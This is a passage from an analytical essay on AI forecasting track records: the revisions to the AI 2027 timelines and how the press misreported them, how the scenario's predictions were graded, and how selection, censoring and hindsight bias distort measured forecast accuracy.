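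Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not represent a typical run of their model, and that they had adjusted one benchmark forecast by judgement after fitting a curve to it. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought acceleration was plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They argued that their main conclusion was that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by 2027.

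This defence works for a claim about a serious possibility, but not for a particular median. One commenter complained that the authors had tuned the model's free parameters to match their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He also said he was reluctant to add a prominent warning about those judgements, because some readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and admitted this could be motivated reasoning. Another commenter saw the model as a check that the story didn't contradict known trends. That seems the best use for it, but such a check adds little independent evidence for the date, just as Cotra's spreadsheet added little to the assumptions people typed into it.

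In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before it could do all of the coding. This was the change newspapers reported.

### The delay in the newspapers

In January 2026, the Guardian published a report headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner reprinted it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which opens with Kokotajlo rolling back his timeline for "AI doom". According to *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian translation on Dnes.bg, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and their new forecast put superintelligence in 2034.

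AI Futures Project listed three errors in articles by the Guardian and other papers. The articles compared the mode of the authors' old forecast with the new model's output when every parameter was set to its median. They also treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view, and some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

The second error was understandable because the model's website opened with Lifland's settings, although a note in the corner identified them as his. Those settings put the coding date in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in late 2029 and superintelligence roughly a year after that, so the Guardian's date of 2034 was about three years later than he expected.

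The article could have avoided this by quoting slightly more of Kokotajlo's November 2025 post. He wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that the team's timelines, already longer than 2027 at publication, were now "a bit longer still". The sentence continued, "'around 2030, lots of uncertainty though' is what I say these days." Both the Bulgarian version and a Romanian one, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, end the quotation just before the date.

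A fair comparison uses the same statistic, milestone and person on both dates:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year in the title with the Guardian's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The charge that the Guardian implied confidence is the weakest of the three, because both translations state that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The article correctly described what it was comparing, but the comparison itself was wrong.

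Articles further from the source also left out that 2027 was only the most likely year. *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, on the Croatian site Bug.hr, covers the same news under a headline that means "He predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027", although nobody dies in the AI 2027 scenario until 2030. It gives both the early 2030s and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence*, on the Irish site TechCentral, moves the extinction later, from 2030 to the "mid-2030s".

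The error continued after the authors corrected it. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. He had actually moved it from 2028 to December 2030, and by October he had moved it to an earlier date.

### Whether the title invited the mistake

The AI Futures Project conceded that the comparison was "tricky" for journalists because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". One reader who expected a backlash in 2028 had wanted the authors to predict it somewhere more visible than a footnote.

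A stronger argument for critics is that AI 2027 is named after a year, says it aims at predictive accuracy and calls its story a best guess, which gives people good reason to treat 2027 as its forecast. Lifland said on AXRP that for timelines and other major points the team had tried to depict what it considered most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. That account is a little loose, and reporters can hardly be expected to know which statistic the title stands for if the team wasn't sure.

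The critic who posted *my ai predictions for 2027* on LessWrong thought the AI 2027 scenario was far too fast and imagined gloating over a glass of eggnog at Christmas 2027. The AI 2027 team replied that the post seemed to be saying only that timelines were longer than 2027, and "we actually all agree on that". The two sides disagreed less than the critic had assumed, since neither expected AGI by that Christmas.

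Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, which gave AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2029. "Probably" was therefore barely accurate, and it hid a large disagreement between the two men. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

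Marcus made a better argument when the scenario was published, calling it "a work of fiction" and saying that things were vastly more likely to go differently. That is true of any detailed story. If a scenario makes ten independent claims that each have an 80% chance of coming true, all ten will come true only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Lifland accepts this, and says the team included details it thought unlikely because the story would have been vague without them. We can't judge whether the date was reasonable from the low probability of the whole story, but that low probability is a reason not to plan national policy around the plot.

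*AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, may cause the same trouble. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, but readers who take the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as successive forecasts will infer a thirteen-year delay that none of the authors predicted.

### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

The AI Futures Project published a list of both men's past medians with its correction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved its authors' dates earlier. The coding columns below begin with the "automated coder", a milestone from the December 2025 model. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

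| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: AGI | Kokotajlo: coding | Lifland: AGI | Lifland: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – | – | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | – | – |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | January 2035 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 |

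Some of the years listed as Kokotajlo's AGI medians, especially the early ones, do not exactly match what he said. The 2070 figure is Lifland's later guess at the median implied by Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast, which gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The November 2020 entry is based on a remark about a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, which is a different event from AGI and could come before or after it. The April 2025 entry is based on a statement about the "intelligence explosion". The authors labelled their sources clearly, but these differences are lost when people copy only the years.

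Kokotajlo's largest change came in 2020, when he moved his median twenty years earlier, to the date he also got by putting his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet. From then until the autumn of 2026, his medians all fell between 2027 and 2030. Lifland's moved much further. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060, the same as Karnofsky's. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He and Kokotajlo were about twenty years apart in 2022 and three years apart by the time they published together.

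People who say that Kokotajlo keeps pushing AGI back are right about the year after January 2025, when his median moved from 2027 to December 2030. That is more than three times as fast as the date would have to move for AGI to stay twenty years away, as in the joke. But that year wasn't typical of his forecasts. His median had stayed at 2027 since December 2022, so the time left until AGI had fallen from about four and a half years to two and a half. His forecasts had also shifted to much earlier dates between 2018 and 2022, and they shifted earlier again from April 2026.

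In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave several reasons for moving their forecasts earlier. METR had released a new version of its task suite, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the task length AI would have to reach for full coding automation from three years to one. That cut was the kind of judgement titotal had criticized, though it moved the forecast earlier, unlike the judgements that had delayed it the previous year.

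Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. From then on, their forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. They admitted that they hadn't thought much about this assumption before, and that some of them had already been making it while their documents implied the opposite. The assumption could therefore explain part of the difference between two of their dates. If a pause comes, these later forecasts should be voided instead of counted as misses.

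### Grading the scenario's pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events are moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. It assigns each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

At that pace, the story's events from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months instead of 21. The takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would then begin around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow.

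The average covers very different things:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The software score had started at 72% and rose only 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 predicted. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. The measure furthest behind was how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies, and the story depends on this measure most. The authors estimated that it had made only about 17% of the predicted progress, partly because they had since decided that the initial speedup was smaller than they had thought.

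The authors reported that progress in the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. This comparison is the better test of what they believed. They also reported that progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error but is the better basis for testing what they told people.

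The result also depends on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power. The authors chose the method that made their scenario look worse because they thought computing power deserves less weight than what AI can do with it, which is reasonable. They also published a spreadsheet so that others could check the arithmetic.

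They later raised the figure to about 75%, and in August 2026 to between 70% and 90%. For the August figure they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It is reasonable to drop old predictions from an estimate of current speed, but a reader who sees 65% become 70% to 90% will assume that AI sped up, when part of the change comes from using a different list of predictions. Some of the increase was real, because revenue had by then overtaken the scenario's projection.

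Readers can want another grader without suspecting Kokotajlo and Lifland of dishonesty, because the two wrote the predictions, chose which to count, decided how to average them, and use the result to set their next forecast. Their organization is also best known for AI 2027. Grading predictions made in words takes even more judgement. For example, the two supported one passage by noting that companies now update their models frequently, but a reader who had taken the passage to mean retraining every day or week gave it "a B- to B".

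In August the authors recorded several wrong predictions. AI 2027 had China gathering its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company. The authors said their biggest error was on how much the public cared about AI, which had hardly changed by one survey measure.

### November 2026

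On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so they estimated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. By that measure, AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate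 all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, he loses more than 4.6 bits on the logarithmic score, a larger penalty than Christiano's for the olympiad. The authors acknowledged that their model had been wrong and set out possible reasons. This time they had underestimated the pace of progress, after a year in which newspapers had mocked them for overestimating it.

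But the 1.7 estimate may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so almost nobody outside the company can check the estimate.

Ramez Naam came to nearly the opposite conclusion that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the task lengths in *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real research work was much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the research tasks AI could complete were far shorter than the scenario implied. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario required. Naam's data have the strength of coming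 from real work, but they include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable figures. Progress can therefore be five months ahead of the scenario on one measure at one company and well behind it on another measure at two others.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought most of the change was overdue, since anyone who had listened to the companies should have expected METR's findings.

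The title of the November update says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "After All", a phrase Kokotajlo repeated. The new forecast is stronger than the original, though the phrase makes it sound like a return to it. In April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. They now think the decisive step will probably come in that year. If it does, people will say that *AI 2027* was right, and the authors will deserve some credit, but only for the probability they gave at the time. Their mid-2025 model gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. If such coders arrive by then, the penalty for that forecast will be between 1.3 and 2 bits, more than the 1 bit for a coin toss. If none arrive, it will be between 0.4 and 0.7 bits.

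### The 2021 essay as a credential

The launch post introduced Kokotajlo as a researcher "whose previous AI predictions have held up well", and the front page cited "previous forecasting successes". Both claims rest mainly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes 2022 to 2026 year by year.

His co-authors credit it with foreseeing that models would work through problems by writing out intermediate steps, that companies would use more computing power to run models as well as to train them, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. Few people were saying any of this in 2021, and these predictions describe much of what happened in the next four years. The essay also predicted that chatbots would become popular and that AI assistants would arrive in earnest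 by 2026.

The essay also contained large mistakes. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to transform politics and split the internet into separate territories, each with its own approved opinions. One of the *AI 2027* authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. Another prediction was too slow. The essay has AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. People sometimes confuse the two scenarios. One critic counted the missing propaganda against *AI 2027*, and one of its authors pointed out that the prediction came from the earlier essay.

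One accurate essay is some evidence that its author is good at forecasting. If one forecaster in ten has real skill, and a skilled forecaster would write an essay this accurate half the time while the others would do so one time in ten, then the essay raises the chance that its author is skilled from 10% to about 36%. That is a large increase, but luck is still the more likely explanation. The calculation also assumes that whoever picked the essay did so before knowing how accurate it would be.

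Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also demonstrates a narrower skill than the one *AI 2027* needs, as he has said himself. The essay extended trends in ordinary AI progress and imagined their effects, whereas *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then tries to describe an intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed. He said it would be a huge achievement if the newer scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as the older one did when he was writing. The essay is a fair reason to take the 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* seriously, but it offers almost no evidence about how long AI would take to get from automating code to superintelligence. The authors' disagreement with their own August model shows how hard it is to forecast even the first part of that step.

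## How selection and memory change the measured accuracy of past forecasts

The launch post for *AI 2027* recommended Kokotajlo partly because one of his earlier essays had predicted events well. Readers can check that essay against events, but they can't tell from it how many other forecasts he made, or whether his co-authors would have mentioned it if it had turned out badly. Someone could quote a hundred old forecasts word for word, with every probability and condition, and still badly mislead readers about how good the forecasters were by choosing mostly forecasts that came true.

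### Quoting only the hits or only the misses

Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, and ten of them happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A writer who believes that experts underestimate change cites only the ten events that happened, which she had called unlikely, while a writer who believes that experts exaggerate cites only the other forty, which she had given a real chance. Both writers report her forecasts correctly, but each selection makes her look less accurate than she was.

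| Forecasts quoted | Her stated chance | Share that happened | Average Brier score | How she looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | Well calibrated |
| The ten that happened | 20% | 100% | 0.64 | Far too cautious |
| The forty that did not | 20% | 0% | 0.04 | Too bold |

Readers who mistook either short list for her whole record would be very confident in a false conclusion about her accuracy. If the events were independent, the chance that ten 20% events all happen would be about one in ten million, and the chance that none of forty happens would be about one in 7,500.

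People naturally quote old forecasts when something surprising has happened, which can distort a forecaster's apparent accuracy even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 50 events a 20% chance, and ten of them happened. If people quote half of her forecasts about the events that happened and one in twenty of the rest, the public sees five forecasts of events that happened and two of events that didn't. Events she called 20% likely then seem to happen 71% of the time. Retellings of Steinhardt's 2021 contest often create a similar distortion by leaving out the benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast.

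### Dates that have not come due

Forecasts of AGI have a further problem, called censoring, because most of their dates are still in the future. Suppose six people predict that AGI will arrive 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 years from now, and after 20 years it has not arrived. The two forecasts that have come due were both wrong, and this would be true whether AGI arrives in year 25, in year 55 or never. The person who said 35 may be right, but nobody can count her forecast as a success for another 15 years.

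Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that passes is a failed forecast, however good the forecasters are. Someone who says in 2026 that "every past AGI date that has come due has failed" is therefore only saying that AGI does not exist yet. The failures also come disproportionately from the people who gave the earliest dates, as in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

A fairer test is to judge all six people on the same question, whether AGI would arrive by year 20. Two implied that it would and four that it would not, so four of the six were right. This credits the people with later dates for being right so far, though it can't show which of them will be closest.

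The two failures do carry some information. Suppose you initially thought exactly one of the six dates was right and had no idea which. You would have given year 25 a 17% chance at the start and 25% by year 20, when only four dates remain. If you had instead kept half of your probability for AGI arriving after year 55 or never, and split the rest evenly among the six dates, that half would grow to 60% by year 20, and year 25 would rise from 8% to 10%. The early failures should therefore make you expect AGI later than you did at the start, even though they make each remaining date more likely. They count against the next date in particular only if its forecaster used the same method as the people who failed.

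### What forecasters remember

When nobody wrote a forecast down, the only record is memory. Fischhoff and Beyth described the classic experiment on this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 technical report that they published as an article in 1975. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or declaring the trip a success (Bernstein, 2016).

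After the trips, the researchers asked the same people, without having warned them of a memory test, to recall their estimates as accurately as they could and to say which of the events had happened. According to a summary by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of those tested three to six months later showed hindsight bias about events they believed had happened, recalling higher probabilities than they had given. Blank and colleagues add that Fischhoff later found similar distortions when people learned the answer to a factual question, such as where the story of Aladdin comes from.

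A forecaster who remembers her forecast as closer to the outcome than it was, even if she does so sincerely, improves her score whether or not the event happens. Suppose she gave an event a 30% chance. If it happens and she remembers saying 50%, her Brier score (lower is better) falls from 0.49 to 0.25. If it does not happen and she remembers saying 15%, her score falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

Several pieces of evidence in debates about AI forecasts are recollections, including Wei's memory of how unlikely he had thought an olympiad gold medal was and much of the defence of Open Philanthropy's record. Faulty memory can also make a forecast sound worse than it was, as when Hinton forgot the hedge in his radiology forecast.

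Forecasters who remember their predictions exactly can still refuse to count a miss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from political experts and studied how they explained the ones that failed. Many said they had been wrong only about the timing, or that the event had almost happened. Experts whose predictions came true were much less likely to say they had almost been wrong. If people look for excuses for their misses but accept their hits without question, their accuracy will seem higher, even if every excuse is good.

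Hinton defended his radiology forecast as wrong only about timing, and Kurzweil has prepared the same defence for his 2029 date. This defence can be sound, but a forecaster who wants credit for a near miss should say beforehand how near it has to be, and accept a matching reduction in credit for forecasts that only narrowly come true.

### A tournament on Metaculus

Selection and memory distort measured accuracy less when people register their forecasts in advance and somebody later scores all of them, as happened in the 2022 tournament. Open Philanthropy commissioned another such tournament from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress covering periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the site's combined forecasts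 had been biased towards fast or slow progress.

For each question, he found where the true value fell in the distribution that Metaculus gave when the question closed. If a crowd is unbiased and appropriately confident, a tenth of the outcomes should fall below its 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Across all the questions, he found no evidence of a departure from that pattern.

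But when he divided the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and in the number of papers on particular topics. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. The overall result of "no bias" came from averaging errors in opposite directions, so a different mix of questions would have given a different result. A writer could cite this tournament as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, overestimate it, or are about right.

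Prieto doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. The supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the resolved questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about forecasting since then. The other 42 questions had not resolved, and their results may differ from those of the 69 that had.

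The forecasts were not very good. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. When the crowd overestimated, it was often wrong by a lot. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas with a calibrated crowd it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

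Even with a complete record of registered forecasts, measured accuracy depends on which questions the analyst counts as being about AI. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. A March 2023 analysis of a sample of AI questions found that Metaculus did worse on them than on its other questions. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, on which its forecasts clearly beat chance and did slightly better than the critic had claimed, though still worse than its average.

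### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a smaller exercise with a single end date. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, forecasting where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
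|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 matches a strong reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
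| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, though respondents underestimated Cybench by 20 points. They expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached, and more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. On each question, 35% to 39% of respondents also gave a valid range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, about 77% of those ranges contained the answer, but only 58% did for revenue.

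The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, within a point of the result, but it combined two groups whose errors went in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on the benchmark, while the survey was open. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

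Some forecasts missed partly because the organizers gave respondents outdated starting figures. The organizers listed the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Their revenue figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8 times in the year.

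Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to "high". In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said they would declare the question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch AI later listed it as having resolved "yes". The median forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolved "yes", but is not scored if the question is ambiguous.

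AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and X, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. *AI Futures Project's Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that because this group's benchmark forecasts were about right, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030. There is reason to reject that inference, because forecasters can predict benchmark scores correctly and still doubt that those scores bring HLMI close. In the survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. They did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

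AI Futures Project also reported how its own staff ranked. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. Kokotajlo came 41st, but he had answered before o3, and among the 138 people who did so he came 8th. These are good results, and the correction for timing is fair. But the list covers only staff who agreed to attach their names, and people who expect to do badly have more reason to stay anonymous. (Lifland stayed off the list because he was in charge of scoring.)

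The organizers opened a new survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so nobody can score it properly until the year ends.

### Cotra scores herself

Cotra came third in the survey for 2025. She reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. People usually say that forecasters make the reverse mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be, and Prieto's tournament had produced a similar result. Cotra had the impression that she had made the usual mistake herself in earlier years, but she couldn't check this because she hadn't registered clear predictions then.

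She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion and wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question. She considered the excuse that she had misread it as asking for the companies' total sales in 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. But she reasoned that she must have reached her answer by multiplying the organizers' annualized starting figure, so the match was a coincidence. A forecaster relying on memory could easily have accepted the excuse and counted the forecast as accurate.

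A better defence of her forecast is that the organizers' starting figure was low. She multiplied their $4.5 billion by about 3.8, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion.

She registered forecasts again for 2026, including forecasts for an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she checked all ten on Planned Obsolescence, not only the striking ones. AI had played Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old, and several systems had solved every problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. AI had probably managed the easier game-design task too. It was still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving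 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

A check in August is also subject to censoring, because AI may still do the remaining tasks before the end of December. The check can show that some forecasts were too slow, but not yet that others were too fast. Cotra also pointed out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Faster progress on those ten tasks may not mean equally fast progress on the messy ones she left out.

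Even carefully registered forecasts can leave room for dispute. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' annualized revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, which she describes as roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion. It is a 3.6-fold increase, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. If revenue comes in near $150 billion, an admirer could quote the multiple to argue that the forecast was accurate, while a critic could quote the dollar figure to argue that it was too low.

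### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has registered very few forecasts, so people who argue about his record have to build one from his writings. In May 2022, the forum user Jotto999 complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds in "excruciatingly predictable directions" but did not enter forecasts of his own. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always warns that a recession may be near and takes credit whenever the market falls.

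Jotto999 set four conditions for a track record. The forecasts must be recorded beforehand, clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, expressed as numbers, and numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking. He praised Yudkowsky's bets with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan, but two bets are too few to meet the last condition. Yudkowsky had said that he avoided naming years because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and because timelines could harm people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

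Jotto999 originally wrote in the post that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo replied that the quotations didn't show this, and that he would have formed an unfairly low opinion of Yudkowsky if he had read only the opening. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied".

One of the Metaculus forecasters also defended the group, which had moved its date for a weak form of AGI much earlier after the release of Gato, a DeepMind system that handled both language and games. He had not doubted that AI could do each, but he had been unsure whether anyone would bother to combine them in a single system, as the question required. Gato showed that someone would, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. In his case, the change was a reasonable response to the question's detailed requirements, though Yudkowsky had seen the group's shift as a slow reaction to AI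 progress.

Yudkowsky had also said that events had favoured him in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve itself very suddenly. The replies to Jotto999 show how much that judgment depends on which statements are picked. Zack Davis pointed to Hanson's prediction, which language models have refuted, that AI would learn to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been right about general methods and that Hanson's very long timelines looked bad. But he thought Yudkowsky's scenario of a handful of people suddenly taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

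Another commenter, habryka, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected small teams to keep pushing the field forward. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Christiano concluded that "people should actually predict something about the world" if such arguments are to change anyone's beliefs. Davis warned, about his own example, that people can almost always find a reason why their side was less surprised by what happened.

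### Garfinkel's cherry-picked examples

A month after Jotto999's post, Ben Garfinkel listed six items that he thought counted against Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). By then Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel wanted to stop newcomers from adopting that estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

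Two of the six items were clear misses. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. The others included his side of the debate with Hanson and two cases in which Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had overrated an argument. Those count as misses only if the reader shares Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments.

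Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In a footnote, he defended the method as fair when somebody is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier and used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to argue that each one was the main belief behind a stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he realized he couldn't defend this and described them as cherry-picked instead.

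That label is honest, but it limits what the examples can prove. The six failures show that Yudkowsky's record is not spotless. They can't establish how often he is wrong, since a critic could write the same essay about someone with six failures in eight attempts or six in two hundred. They also can't show that he is less reliable than other researchers, because Garfinkel did not search the others' early writings in the same way. Neither the list nor Yudkowsky's own claims meet Jotto999's conditions for a track record.

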